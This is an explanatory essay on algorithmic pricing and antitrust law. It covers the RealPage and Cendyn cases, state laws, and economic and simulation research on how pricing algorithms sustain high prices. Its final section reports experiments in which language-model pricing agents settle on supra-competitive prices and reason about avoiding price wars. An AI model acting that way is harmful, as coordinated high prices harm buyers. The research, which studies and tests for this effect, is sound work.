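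RealPage is the largest seller of rent-setting software to American landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how the software worked. Two of RealPage's products used competing landlords' rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage and the landlords allegedly knew that the products would align rents, and talked of a rising tide lifting all ships. The software never recommended a rent below a floor based on competitors' data, but it could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling. It also raised the recommended rent once a type of apartment reached its target occupancy.

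RealPage also worked to get its advice accepted. According to the Justice Department, it encouraged landlords to let the software approve its own recommendations and employed pricing advisers. One RealPage executive told a landlord that competitors' data could help it find days when it could raise a rent by $50 instead of $10. Another landlord wrote that using other subscribers' private data was "classic price fixing". That is one customer's opinion, but it weakens the argument that users saw the product as an ordinary forecasting tool.

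The Justice Department did not need to show that landlords had agreed on particular rents. It alleged that they had agreed with RealPage to share sensitive data and to use software that aligned their pricing. It also alleged that some landlords had dealt with each other directly. A manager at Greystar, a large landlord, allegedly gave a counterpart at Willow Bridge Greystar's settings for accepting recommendations automatically. Because of such contacts, the case is an imperfect test of what software can do by itself.

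In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, a working paper first issued in 2023, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied whether pricing software affected rents. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps than other buildings, as would be expected if it only gave landlords better information. But rents were also higher in areas where more landlords used the software. A test similar to the one that had counted against common ownership in breakfast cereal favoured coordination over independent pricing. They estimated the extra cost at about $25 a month per apartment. Landlords chose when to adopt the software, so some of the difference in rents between areas may have other causes.

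RealPage settled on 24 November 2025. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported. The main terms are:

- **Recommendations.** When the software prices an apartment, it may use public information and the owner's own private data. It may not use competitors' private data, with narrow exceptions. One lets a building without two years of records borrow data from a building in another metropolitan area.
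- **Age of training data.** RealPage may train its models only on private data that are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. It may treat data that are 16 months old as coming from an expired lease.
- **Geography.** RealPage's three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas. Future models that learn from private data may not distinguish between parts of the country at all.
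- **Price limits and acceptance.** The software must let rents fall below the floor by the same percentage as it lets them rise above the ceiling, and each landlord sets that percentage. RealPage may not require or reward acceptance of its recommendations.
- **Supervision.** A monitor checks compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months, and officials may inspect the code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

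A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). The state's attorney general told WSOC-TV that North Carolina's own case was continuing.

The terms are strict about data and features that discourage price cuts. A landlord cannot use year-old leases to detect a discount that a rival offered last week. But the department's explanation includes no rule about what the software should maximise, and competing landlords may keep using the same models. RealPage is barred from training most of those models on rents, however, which makes it harder for them to learn from years in which clients' rents moved together.

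The settlement also restricts artificial demand curves, which contain nobody's private information. RealPage can substitute one when a building has too few records of its own, but competing buildings with different owners can't use the same curve. The department was worried that a shared curve could align their rents because the landlords would be relying on the same assumptions, even if they exchanged no secrets.

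Willow Bridge settled in July 2026. It manages more than 240,000 apartments for many owners, so it could act as a hub itself. Under the terms in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), its in-house software may not pool different owners' data, even when all of them are its clients. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) also bars Willow Bridge from agreeing with competitors, even tacitly, on which pricing software to use. The restrictions cover any software that generates or recommends rents, but not general-purpose spreadsheets such as Excel. A landlord who asked a general-purpose AI model to set rents would probably be using the kind of software they cover.

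### Two courts and one hotel program

Two federal appeals courts have considered guests' claims about Cendyn's hotel software under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claims in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, which concerned hotels in Las Vegas. In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived the claims in the Atlantic City case. *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, attributes the different results mostly to what the guests in each case had alleged.

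| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | The hotels' separate licences with Cendyn together restrained trade | The hotels agreed with one another through Cendyn |
| Competitors' private data | No allegation that the software pooled or shared them | The software allegedly pooled them in real time and used them to advise competitors |
| Freedom to reject advice | No allegation that hotels had to accept | Hotels allegedly accepted 90%, and Cendyn discouraged overrides |
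| Result | Dismissal upheld | Claims revived |

The Las Vegas guests had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim before the appeal, so the Ninth Circuit considered only the licences. It regarded them as ordinary sales contracts that left every hotel free to set its own prices. The judges added that their analysis might have been different if the guests had alleged that Cendyn shared hotels' confidential information with other licensees, which is almost exactly what the Atlantic City guests alleged.

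Neither court has decided whether the software pools data. At this stage, the Third Circuit had to treat the guests' allegations as true and decide whether they made an agreement plausible. The trial judge had wanted a fuller explanation of how the algorithm passed information between hotels, but the Third Circuit replied that the guests could not give one before examining Cendyn's proprietary software. The appeals court wrote that it was reaching no conclusion about how the software works, and it sent the case back to the trial court, where the guests will need evidence.

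The hotels adopted the software at different times between 2004 and 2018, and the trial judge thought this counted against a conspiracy. The appeals court focused instead on what the hotels did once they were all using it. It also pointed out that the software might begin to coordinate prices only after more competitors had joined and supplied their data. This is sensible, since a vendor with only one customer can't coordinate prices between competitors.

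The price evidence is less convincing than the court suggested. The guests alleged that from 2017 to 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 the hotels sold 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Collusion would produce this pattern, but so would rising costs, which raise prices and reduce sales even when firms compete. The Hard Rock, which used the software and opened in 2018, did not fit the pattern. Its prices showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose.

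The court gave particular weight to gambling. A casino-hotel wants guests in its rooms partly because they will gamble, so it has an extra reason to cut rates when rooms are empty. The court wrote that "we can think of no other explanation," reasoning that the hotels would have kept rates up only if each knew the others would not undercut it.

Tacit collusion is another explanation, and the gambling revenue does not make it less likely. Suppose every sale in the two-firm market also brings in 3 at the casino. The competitive price falls from 4 to 2 and the joint-profit price from 6 to 4.5. The gain from undercutting the joint-profit price once rises from 4.5 to about 7, but the loss in each later period also rises, from 4 to 6.25. Both grow by 56%, so the hotels must be just as patient as before to resist undercutting. High room rates would therefore be good evidence that the hotels were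 not competing normally, but weaker evidence that they had agreed on rates.

The allegations about what people knew and said bear more directly on whether the hotels had an agreement. The guests claimed that each hotel knew its competitors were providing private data and getting recommendations based on the same pool of data. A former Cendyn vice president had publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and Cendyn allegedly led discussions with hotel managers about avoiding price wars.

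The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that used the same Excel formula would also be breaking the law. The Third Circuit accepted that courts should not condemn a whole industry for using the same software. It treated Rainmaker differently because of the pooled data and because each hotel could allegedly be confident that its competitors would not undercut it. The judges wrote that, on the facts alleged, Rainmaker operated as "a single decision-maker or hub" for most of the market. They meant decisions about room prices, and did not suggest that Cendyn ran the hotels.

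The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks the Ninth Circuit was wrong. He argues that a vendor that collects and distributes data runs an information exchange, which is often legal, but that the arrangement becomes price-fixing if each client also commits to charging the price the vendor recommends, even if the clients promise one another nothing. Hovenkamp points out that the Las Vegas hotels followed most recommendations and could have the software upload prices automatically. But the hotels could follow most recommendations without having committed to do so. The guests had also abandoned their strongest claim before the Ninth Circuit ruled.

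The Supreme Court declined to hear *Gibson* on 20 April 2026, which leaves the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it. The Third Circuit did not revive the Atlantic City case until three months later, so the justices had no second appellate ruling to compare with the Ninth Circuit's. Trial courts still reach different results. According to Arnold & Porter, a judge in Washington state let a price-fixing claim against the property software company Yardi go ahead in 2024, and a judge in Illinois dismissed a case against the travel technology company Amadeus in March 2026.

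### State laws and the petrol-station suit

Some states have passed laws without waiting for federal courts to settle the matter. New York amended its antitrust law in 2025 to stop landlords from setting rents with software that collects data from several owners and recommends what to charge. The ban also covers software that uses only public data, so it goes further than the RealPage settlement.

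California's law applies to all industries. Since January 2026 it has prohibited people from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone to adopt a price that such an algorithm recommends. The term covers any method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. California also made it easier to bring a case by no longer requiring plaintiffs to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, which is often the hardest part of a claim based on parallel prices.

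Hovenkamp believes the coercion rule would have changed the result in *Gibson*. That is doubtful because the Las Vegas guests did not allege that anyone had to accept the recommendations. The easier standard for complaints might have helped them more, but only if they had kept their claim that the hotels conspired.

A suit filed in June 2026 is an early test of the California law. The suit concerns software that uses data from competing petrol stations to recommend fuel prices and can send new prices to pumps, store signs and tills. If the software works that way, prices change unless the station owner steps in, whereas previously the owner had to make each change. Whether that amounts to coercion may depend on how easily the owner can switch the feature off.

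### When the vendor sets more than the price

A pricing vendor could be the hidden controller of its customers even if they sometimes reject its advice, because occasional rejections do little to lower prices. This weakens the usual objection that customers are free to reject the advice. For example, if the software recommends a price of 6 to both firms, and each firm ignores it on a random tenth of days and charges 4.5, the firms still collect about 89% of the extra profit that a single owner would make.

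A high rate of acceptance does not prove coordination, though. If the software recommended a price of 4, both firms should accept every time, because neither could do better alone. If it recommended 6, each would have good reason to reject the recommendation and undercut the other. If the firms keep accepting 6, an investigator should ask what stops them from undercutting. The override rules may prevent it, or the firms may expect the software to detect a price cut and recommend lower prices to everyone else.

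The right to reject advice matters more when firms' costs differ. In the earlier example with unequal costs, a single owner would set the price at the second, higher-cost firm to 8, and that firm would earn 8 instead of 9.1. If the second firm rejected advice to charge 8 and charged 6.5, it would earn 12.5, and the first firm's profit would fall from 48 to 39. So as long as clients look after their own profits, a vendor that only gives advice can coordinate them on plans that benefit each of them, but it cannot get one to make a lasting sacrifice for another.

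A vendor that sets only prices also leaves its clients free to compete in other ways. At a price of 6, each extra customer brings in 6 instead of 4, so firms have reason to spend more on advertising, better rooms or free breakfasts. If each firm spends 4 on such things and their efforts cancel out, each firm's profit falls from 36 to the competitive level of 32, although buyers still pay 6. RealPage had some influence beyond the listed rent. Its software used a target for how many apartments to let, and Willow Bridge used the software to help decide on discounts such as a free month.

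These limits would weaken if the vendor's system also controlled purchasing, production and investment at both firms. It could then charge 8 at the second firm, shrink that firm's output and cancel its plans to expand. Because the system would know both firms' costs, it could work out the best plan for the pair. No manager at the second firm would remain to compare its profit of 8 with the 12.5 it could earn by departing from the plan. The firm's owner would see the profit of 8 in the accounts, but would have to guess at the 9.1 the firm could have earned in competition.

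The owner could still cancel the contract, but this would take time if nobody left at the firm knows how to run the business. A commercial vendor also needs its customers to renew. Even a vendor that marketed itself on coordination would have trouble keeping a client that could see it was subsidising a competitor, unless the other clients compensated that client.

If 20 of the 40 manufacturers let one vendor's system run them, the vendor could control them without owning any shares. EU merger law could treat the vendor as their controller if its contracts gave it decisive influence over them. Under the US notification rules, they would still be 20 separate firms unless the contracts also let the vendor name half of each firm's directors. Either way, an investigator could identify the 20 from the vendor's customer list.

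## How learning algorithms keep prices high without communicating

Firms that share neither an owner nor a software vendor may still keep prices above the competitive level through tacit collusion if each has its own pricing program with access to the rival's last price. Economists worked out long ago under what conditions human managers could sustain such collusion. The newer question is whether programs that start with no information about a market can learn to collude on their own.

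### How patient the firms have to be

In the two-firm market, each firm earns 36 per period when both charge 6. A firm that undercuts that price earns 40.5 for one period, then 32 in every later period if its rival permanently returns to a price of 4.

Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping the price at 6 is worth

36 + 36δ + 36δ² + … = 36 ÷ (1 − δ),

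and undercutting is worth

40.5 + 32δ ÷ (1 − δ).

Keeping the price at 6 is at least as profitable as cutting it when 36 ≥ 40.5 × (1 − δ) + 32δ, which means δ ≥ 4.5 ÷ 8.5, or about 0.53. A firm that sets prices daily values tomorrow's profit at almost 100% of today's, so its δ is close to 1, well above this threshold.

The rival does not have to punish undercutting forever. If it charges 4 for two periods and both firms then return to 6, the threshold rises to 0.67. One period at 4 is never enough, because the firm loses only 4 after gaining 4.5 from undercutting. A lower price is easier to sustain. At a price of 5, undercutting gains only about 1.1, so the threshold is 0.27, and the firms still keep three quarters of the extra profit.

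The condition shows only that a high price can last once both firms charge it. Charging 4 in every period is just as stable, and so are many prices in between. The firms therefore need some way to settle on the same price, such as a phone call between managers.

### Learning a price by trial and error

Most of the early experiments used Q-learning, a method that computer scientists developed in the 1980s. The program keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation, here the two prices that the firms charged last period, and each column stands for a price the program could charge now. Each entry is an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. The program then repeats four steps:

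1. It finds the row for last period's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest entry in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random.
3. It observes its profit and the rival's price, which tells it which row comes next.
4. It revises the one entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the next row).

The learning rate, α, is the weight given to a new result relative to old ones. Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. Both firms charged 6 last period, and the table entry for a cut to 4.5 is 700. The program tries the cut and earns 40.5. The best entry in the next row is 660, so the new entry for the cut is 0.85 × 700 + 0.15 × (40.5 + 0.95 × 660), or about 695. The program now rates undercutting slightly lower because of what tends to follow it.

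The program makes random choices less often over time and eventually almost stops making them. Nobody gives it a description of demand or tells it to cooperate.

### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two such programs compete. Each could choose among 15 prices, from a little below the competitive price to a little above the price that maximizes joint profit. Each stored only the last period's prices, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and treated a session as finished once neither program's preferred price had changed in any row for 100,000 periods.

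The profit gain index ended between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. It was 0.85 in the main setting, which would mean a price of about 5.2 in the two-firm example. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

Programs can also earn high profits because they have learned badly, so the researchers tested them in settings where collusion would not be rational. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, set prices close to the competitive level. So did programs that put little weight on future profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, the index was only 0.16. In theory, firms that punish price cuts for ever can sustain the joint-profit price in that market only if the discount factor is at least about 0.4.

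In the best-known test, Calvano and colleagues let the programs settle and then forced one to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases prices climbed back within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs then charged even less than the forced price. The researchers argued that this further drop points to punishment, because prices simply drifting back to their earlier level would not fall further first.

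### A punishment that price rises also set off

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026), casts doubt on that reading. They rebuilt the market, trained 1,024 pairs of programs and then switched learning off. When they forced one program to cut its price, its rival's price fell in nearly every pair, and the cut lost money in 92% of them, which reproduced the original result. But when they forced a program to raise its price to the joint-profit level, the rival's price also fell in 960 of the pairs, even though a firm defending a high price has little reason to punish a rival for charging more. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier.

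The audit also calculated the most profitable plan each program could have followed against its partner, including plans with several price changes in a row. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than carrying on as before. The gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment. The single price cut in the 2020 test was a poor way to cheat, and the programs had stopped experimenting before they found a better one.

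Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then paired programs from different training runs. They measured prices on a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the joint-profit price, and the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In the two-firm example, this drop would lower the profit gain index from 0.89 to 0.24. When the programs faced a hand-written opponent programmed to keep its price high until undercut, 77% of them undercut it within four periods. The programs' tables could have held a different strategy, since the researchers wrote working punishment rules into a table of the same size.

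These programs seem to learn a habit that fits one particular partner. The high price lasts because neither program tries the kind of cheating that would be profitable. The calculation is exact for these programs, but it covers one simulated market and one simple learning method. More capable software might learn real punishments, though buyers pay the high price in either case.

### German petrol stations

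The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time since 2013. Pricing software can therefore track nearby stations' prices almost instantly. This software became widely available to German stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on the stations' margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price.

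No public list shows which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour. For each station, they found the week of the sharpest change in each of four measures: how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals' prices, how it responded to the price of crude oil, and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, according to a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

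A station might adopt the software because its local market is already changing, which would make it hard to separate the software's effect on margins from the market's. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office that subsidises new software for hundreds of stations is unlikely to be reacting to conditions at one of them. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%, with a much stronger effect where a station had local competitors.

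In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing algorithms. Clark and Ershov put the rise at almost 40%, but the marketing research body MSI's (2024) notice for a talk Ershov gave the following year gives the figure as 30%. Better demand forecasting seems unlikely to explain this pattern, because it should also help a station that adopts alone.

An earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), found that in areas with two stations, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted pricing algorithms. The stations also became more likely to cut prices immediately when a rival did, while their response to price rises stayed the same. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned to make undercutting unprofitable, though the simulated programs reacted to cuts and rises alike.

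The main weakness is that the researchers could not see which software each station used. If neighbouring stations bought from one vendor, the vendor may have coordinated them, and the higher margins would be weak evidence of what separate programs learn. Field evidence from other markets points to more than one mechanism. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites Musolff, who found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion, and Brown and MacKay, who showed that all sellers' prices can rise when only some have faster pricing technology.

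### High prices without threats

Many economists use the word collusion only for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding and punishing one another. Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, defined it this way in 2018, and Calvano and colleagues adopted his definition. The definition rests on the belief that, without punishment, a high price must mean some firm is failing to maximise its profit, and that this firm should eventually notice and cut its price.

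In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved that this belief is wrong. Quanta Magazine brought their result to a wider audience in October 2025 with *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*.

The proof concerns programs that leave their owners with no regret. A seller has regret if it would have earned more over many periods by charging some single price throughout. A stricter standard, no swap regret, also rules out gains from replacing every instance of one price with another, such as charging 5 every time the program charged 6. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and two graduate students had shown in 2024 that prices end up competitive if both sellers use programs that meet the stricter standard.

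Prices can stay high when only one of two sellers uses a no-swap-regret program. Suppose costs are zero, buyers will pay at most 1, and all of them go to the cheaper seller. Competition would push the price close to zero. The first seller uses the program. The second ignores whatever the first does and draws its price at random each period from fixed odds. In 37% of periods it charges 1. Otherwise it charges between 0.37 and 1, with the odds set so that, for any price p in that range, it charges more than p with probability 0.37 ÷ p.

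The first seller earns about 0.37 per period whether it charges 0.5 and wins 74% of the sales or charges just under 1 and wins 37%. A tiny change in the odds makes the high price the better choice, and the program learns to charge it. The second seller is cheaper in the other 63% of periods and also earns 0.37 on average. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average for a product that costs nothing to make.

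The second seller's prices never respond to anything, so it cannot be threatening anyone. The first seller's program would have produced competitive prices against a copy of itself. Yet with suitable odds, neither seller can earn more by changing its algorithm while the other keeps its own. Even if the second seller does not find the ideal odds, prices stay well above the competitive level as long as it earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. In that case, the proof guarantees the sellers a smaller share of monopoly revenue than the 74% in this example.

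A regulator who looked for signs of punishment would clear both firms. Hartline told Quanta Magazine that this is the right answer, because "collusion is a two-way thing" and one seller must be able to refuse to collude. He would permit only no-swap-regret programs, and he and his students have devised a test for that property that doesn't require reading the code. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) sets out this approach to regulation. Hartline has a point about blame, since the first seller could hardly have behaved better. But buyers would still pay 0.74, and he accepts that his rule would not prevent every bad outcome when a permitted program competes with a human.

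Estimation errors can also raise prices. In the two-firm market, suppose each firm tries random prices that average 7 and then estimates how its sales depend on its own price, ignoring its rival's. Each will conclude that it sells 19 − 2 × (own price) and will charge 4.75. Both firms then earn 34.4, a profit gain index of 0.61. Either could earn more by alone cutting its price to about 4.2. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) analyses pricing systems that make this kind of error, and *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) studies sellers that learn separately while ignoring one another.

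Economists call high prices of this sort spurious collusion, and critics of the Q-learning experiments suspect that much of the collusion found in them was also spurious. Spurious collusion can end when a firm discovers a more profitable price, but a program that has stopped experimenting may never discover one. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that firms using Q-learning can lock in high prices once they stop experimenting, and gives a minimum probability that this will happen.

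### Long training and delicate settings

The oldest practical objection is that Q-learning takes too long. In one typical setting, the programs in the 2020 experiment needed 850,000 periods to settle. German petrol prices change about once an hour, and at that pace learning would take nearly a century.

Firms could first train their programs in a simulation, but the programs would then face a different rival in the real market. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. The index then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that would still take years if the programs set prices hourly.

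Newer learning methods are faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested programs that update their estimates for many similar prices at once, whereas Q-learning updates one estimate at a time. These programs could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of simulations a one-period price cut was unprofitable. This is the lenient test that the 2026 audit criticised. At one period an hour, 50,000 periods is about six years, whereas margins at German petrol stations started to rise after one year. The petrol software may have needed less time in the market because developers train such programs on past prices and sales before a station uses them. Researchers have also begun to test language-model agents, which need no training in the market.

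The results also depend on choices that a programmer makes:

- **The number of possible prices.** With 100 prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain index of 0.70. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who kept the training time fixed, found that prices fell to 0.24 on their scale, equivalent to a profit gain index of about 0.42 in the two-firm example. When Klein let the two programs take turns in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, they learned a collusive equilibrium if there were few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly ended in cycles, though still above the competitive level.
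- **The amount of experimenting.** A survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), reports that Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude.
- **What the program learns from.** Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted programs price competitively if they also work out what they would have earned at the prices they did not charge.

*Artificial Collusion*, a critique in the journal Management Science, adds that the experimental results depend on competitors using the same algorithm with the same settings and starting at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the critics tried did better. It argues that so much alignment would suggest an explicit cartel agreement. That goes too far, because firms could end up with the same settings by buying the same product and keeping the defaults, though they would then share a vendor.

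There is also no evidence that many firms use Q-learning to set prices, as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out. The 2020 experiment is best read as proof that programs can arrive at high prices without help. Studies like the German one are needed to find out how often they do so in real markets.

### Few rivals, visible prices and separate profits

Pricing programs can respond to each other only if they have access to each other's prices, as German petrol stations do, and keep competing against the same rivals. In the 2020 experiment, the profit gain index fell below 0.6 when one firm entered and left the market at random.

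For an industry like the 40 manufacturers, the number of rivals matters most. If n firms sell identical goods and all buyers choose the cheapest, a firm that undercuts slightly gets the whole market for one period instead of a 1/n share in every period. The firms can then hold the joint-profit price if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.975 for 40. A firm that sets prices daily is patient enough to meet even the higher threshold. Learning to hold that price is harder, because with 15 possible prices, a Q-learning table for 40 firms would have more than 10⁴⁸ entries. A program could track only the average price instead, but it could easily miss a price cut by one firm, since a cut from 6 to 4.5 would lower the average by just 0.6%.

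A single outsider can also bring prices down. In a pricing model by Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), AI agents keep prices high, but this can end when just one human stops using an agent and switches to no-regret pricing. If 20 of the 40 manufacturers kept prices high in this way, any one of the other 20 could be such an outsider.

Each program in these experiments is still rewarded for its own firm's profit, which matters when costs differ. A single owner would favour the low-cost firm, as in the earlier example. But in Calvano and colleagues' experiments with Q-learning programs, when one firm had lower costs, the firm with higher costs received a disproportionate share of the gain from collusion, and total profit was lower than a single owner would have earned.

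## What language-model pricing agents do, and how far it depends on their being alike

A large language model can set prices without the long market training that Q-learning requires, because its training text already includes textbook accounts of how firms compete. A firm can put one in charge of pricing with a paragraph of instructions. Only a few companies make the leading models, so competing firms may well use the same one. If agents keep prices high only when they are alike, a mixture of models might protect buyers.

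### Two agents and two prompts

Most later work builds on the experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), who added new results in 2026. The experiment reuses the simulated market from Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning study. Two sellers each pay 1 to produce a unit. The competitive price is 1.47, and the price that maximizes their joint profit is 1.92. A run lasts 300 periods. In each period, each seller's agent receives its instructions, its cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote in the previous period. It then writes out its reasoning, updates its notes and sets a price. The agents have no formula for demand and can communicate only through prices.

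Both versions of the instructions make long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars. The first, the "profit prompt", adds that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability. The second, the "undercutting prompt", adds that charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales.

The main experiment used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no rival. Over 21 runs with each prompt, prices ended above the competitive level. The undercutting prompt led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit gain index of about 0.55. The profit prompt led to higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to profits close to the maximum. The extra sentence about undercutting gave the agents no new information, since agents with either prompt answered yes every time they were asked whether a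 lower price would sell more.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-prompt runs with GPT-5.2 and found that the effect persisted despite two years of progress in the models. The average price was 1.79, 22% above the competitive price, and the profit gain index was about 0.43.

Prices also stayed high when the two agents had different prompts. The agent with the profit prompt charged more and earned less than its rival. Telling both agents that earlier profit is better than later profit made almost no difference, although in theory impatience should make undercutting more tempting. But that instruction did not say how much better, and more exact wording had a larger effect in other experiments.

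In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the test with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but all prices were lower than with GPT-4. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. The finding that prices differ between the prompts therefore looks more robust than the claim that language models set high prices whatever their instructions.

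### Does concern about price wars raise prices?

Some agents' notes warned against starting a price war. Such a remark might influence the price or might only accompany it. To find out, Fish and colleagues did something that nobody can do with human managers:

1. They returned a finished run to the moment before one of its early periods.
2. They replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, taken from another run, and erased its other notes.
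3. They let the agent choose a price and compared it with the price from the original run.

Over 3,024 such trials, the new sentence raised prices by 0.039 on average. The rise was larger for agents with the undercutting prompt (0.058) than for those with the profit prompt (0.020), which were probably already inclined to avoid price wars. When the researchers inserted sentences that recommended undercutting, prices fell by 0.038, so erasing the notes cannot by itself explain both the rise and the fall.

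The experiment shows that written concern about price wars causes higher prices, but this concern explains only part of the increase. The average price with the undercutting prompt was 0.22 above the competitive level, more than five times the effect of the inserted sentence. The notes also rarely mentioned price wars, doing so in only 239 of about 88,000 sentences.

There is less evidence that agents punished price cuts. For every 1 that a rival cut its price, an agent with the profit prompt cut its own by about 0.10 in the next period, and an agent with the undercutting prompt by about 0.02. The researchers consider this consistent with reward and punishment. But in this market, a seller that cared only about current profit would respond to a small cut near the competitive price by lowering its own price by about 0.4 for every 1. The agents responded less than that, so they did little to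 deter rivals from undercutting them. Their high prices seem to result more from their reluctance to cut prices than from any punishment of rivals.

### Making the two agents different

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested directly whether the agents need to be alike. They used the same market and an open 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They ran each pairing ten times for up to 1,000 periods, stopping early if the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive periods. The prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents a discount factor of zero.

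| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Periods to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Patient agent and a fixed Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% | Did not settle |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | Did not settle |
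| Patient agents of different sizes | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |

The two patient agents set prices almost three quarters of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. In the two-firm market where those prices are 4 and 6, that would be about 5.45. Their written reasons often mentioned stability and avoiding price wars.

**Unequal patience.** Future losses cannot deter a short-sighted agent, so it undercuts its rival whenever that raises its current profit. Keppo and colleagues argue that the patient agent then has less reason to keep its own price high. This explains why the price falls, but not why it stays 10% above the competitive level.

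Price leadership can explain most of the rest. Even a short-sighted seller raises its price when its rival's price goes up, and a patient seller can take advantage of this. In the two-firm market, a patient firm that expects the other to follow does best by charging 4.29, and the other's best reply is 4.07. Both earn more than they would if both charged 4, and neither threatens the other. The same calculation for the simulated market gives prices of about 1.64 and 1.55. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60.

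**Unequal data.** One agent saw only its own prices, sales and profits. In the run described in detail, it settled on 1.60. The other tried a higher price, noticed that its rival did not follow, and eventually settled at 1.55. Sellers can't punish price cuts they don't see. Under Keppo and colleagues' formula, the discount factor needed to hold a price of 6 in the two-firm market rises from 0.53 to 0.92 if rivals notice only one cut in ten. With the same limited data, a more capable model might have inferred a cut from its falling sales.

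Keppo and colleagues see this result as support for the data restrictions in the RealPage settlement. The support is indirect because the settlement mainly restricts private data, while the agent in the experiment lacked its rival's prices, which are public in many markets.

**A different kind of algorithm.** The Q-learning program had first trained against another Q-learning program. The language-model agent tried to hold a steady price, but the program kept jumping between prices, and the agent followed it down. Keppo and colleagues conclude that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm. But Calvano and colleagues found that trained Q-learning programs also lose most of their high prices when they meet an unfamiliar program of their own kind. Prices may therefore have fallen because the partner was unfamiliar rather than because it was a different type of algorithm.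 The pairs that mixed a language model with Q-learning never settled, and the table gives the lower of the two final prices, so their average was higher than the figure shown.

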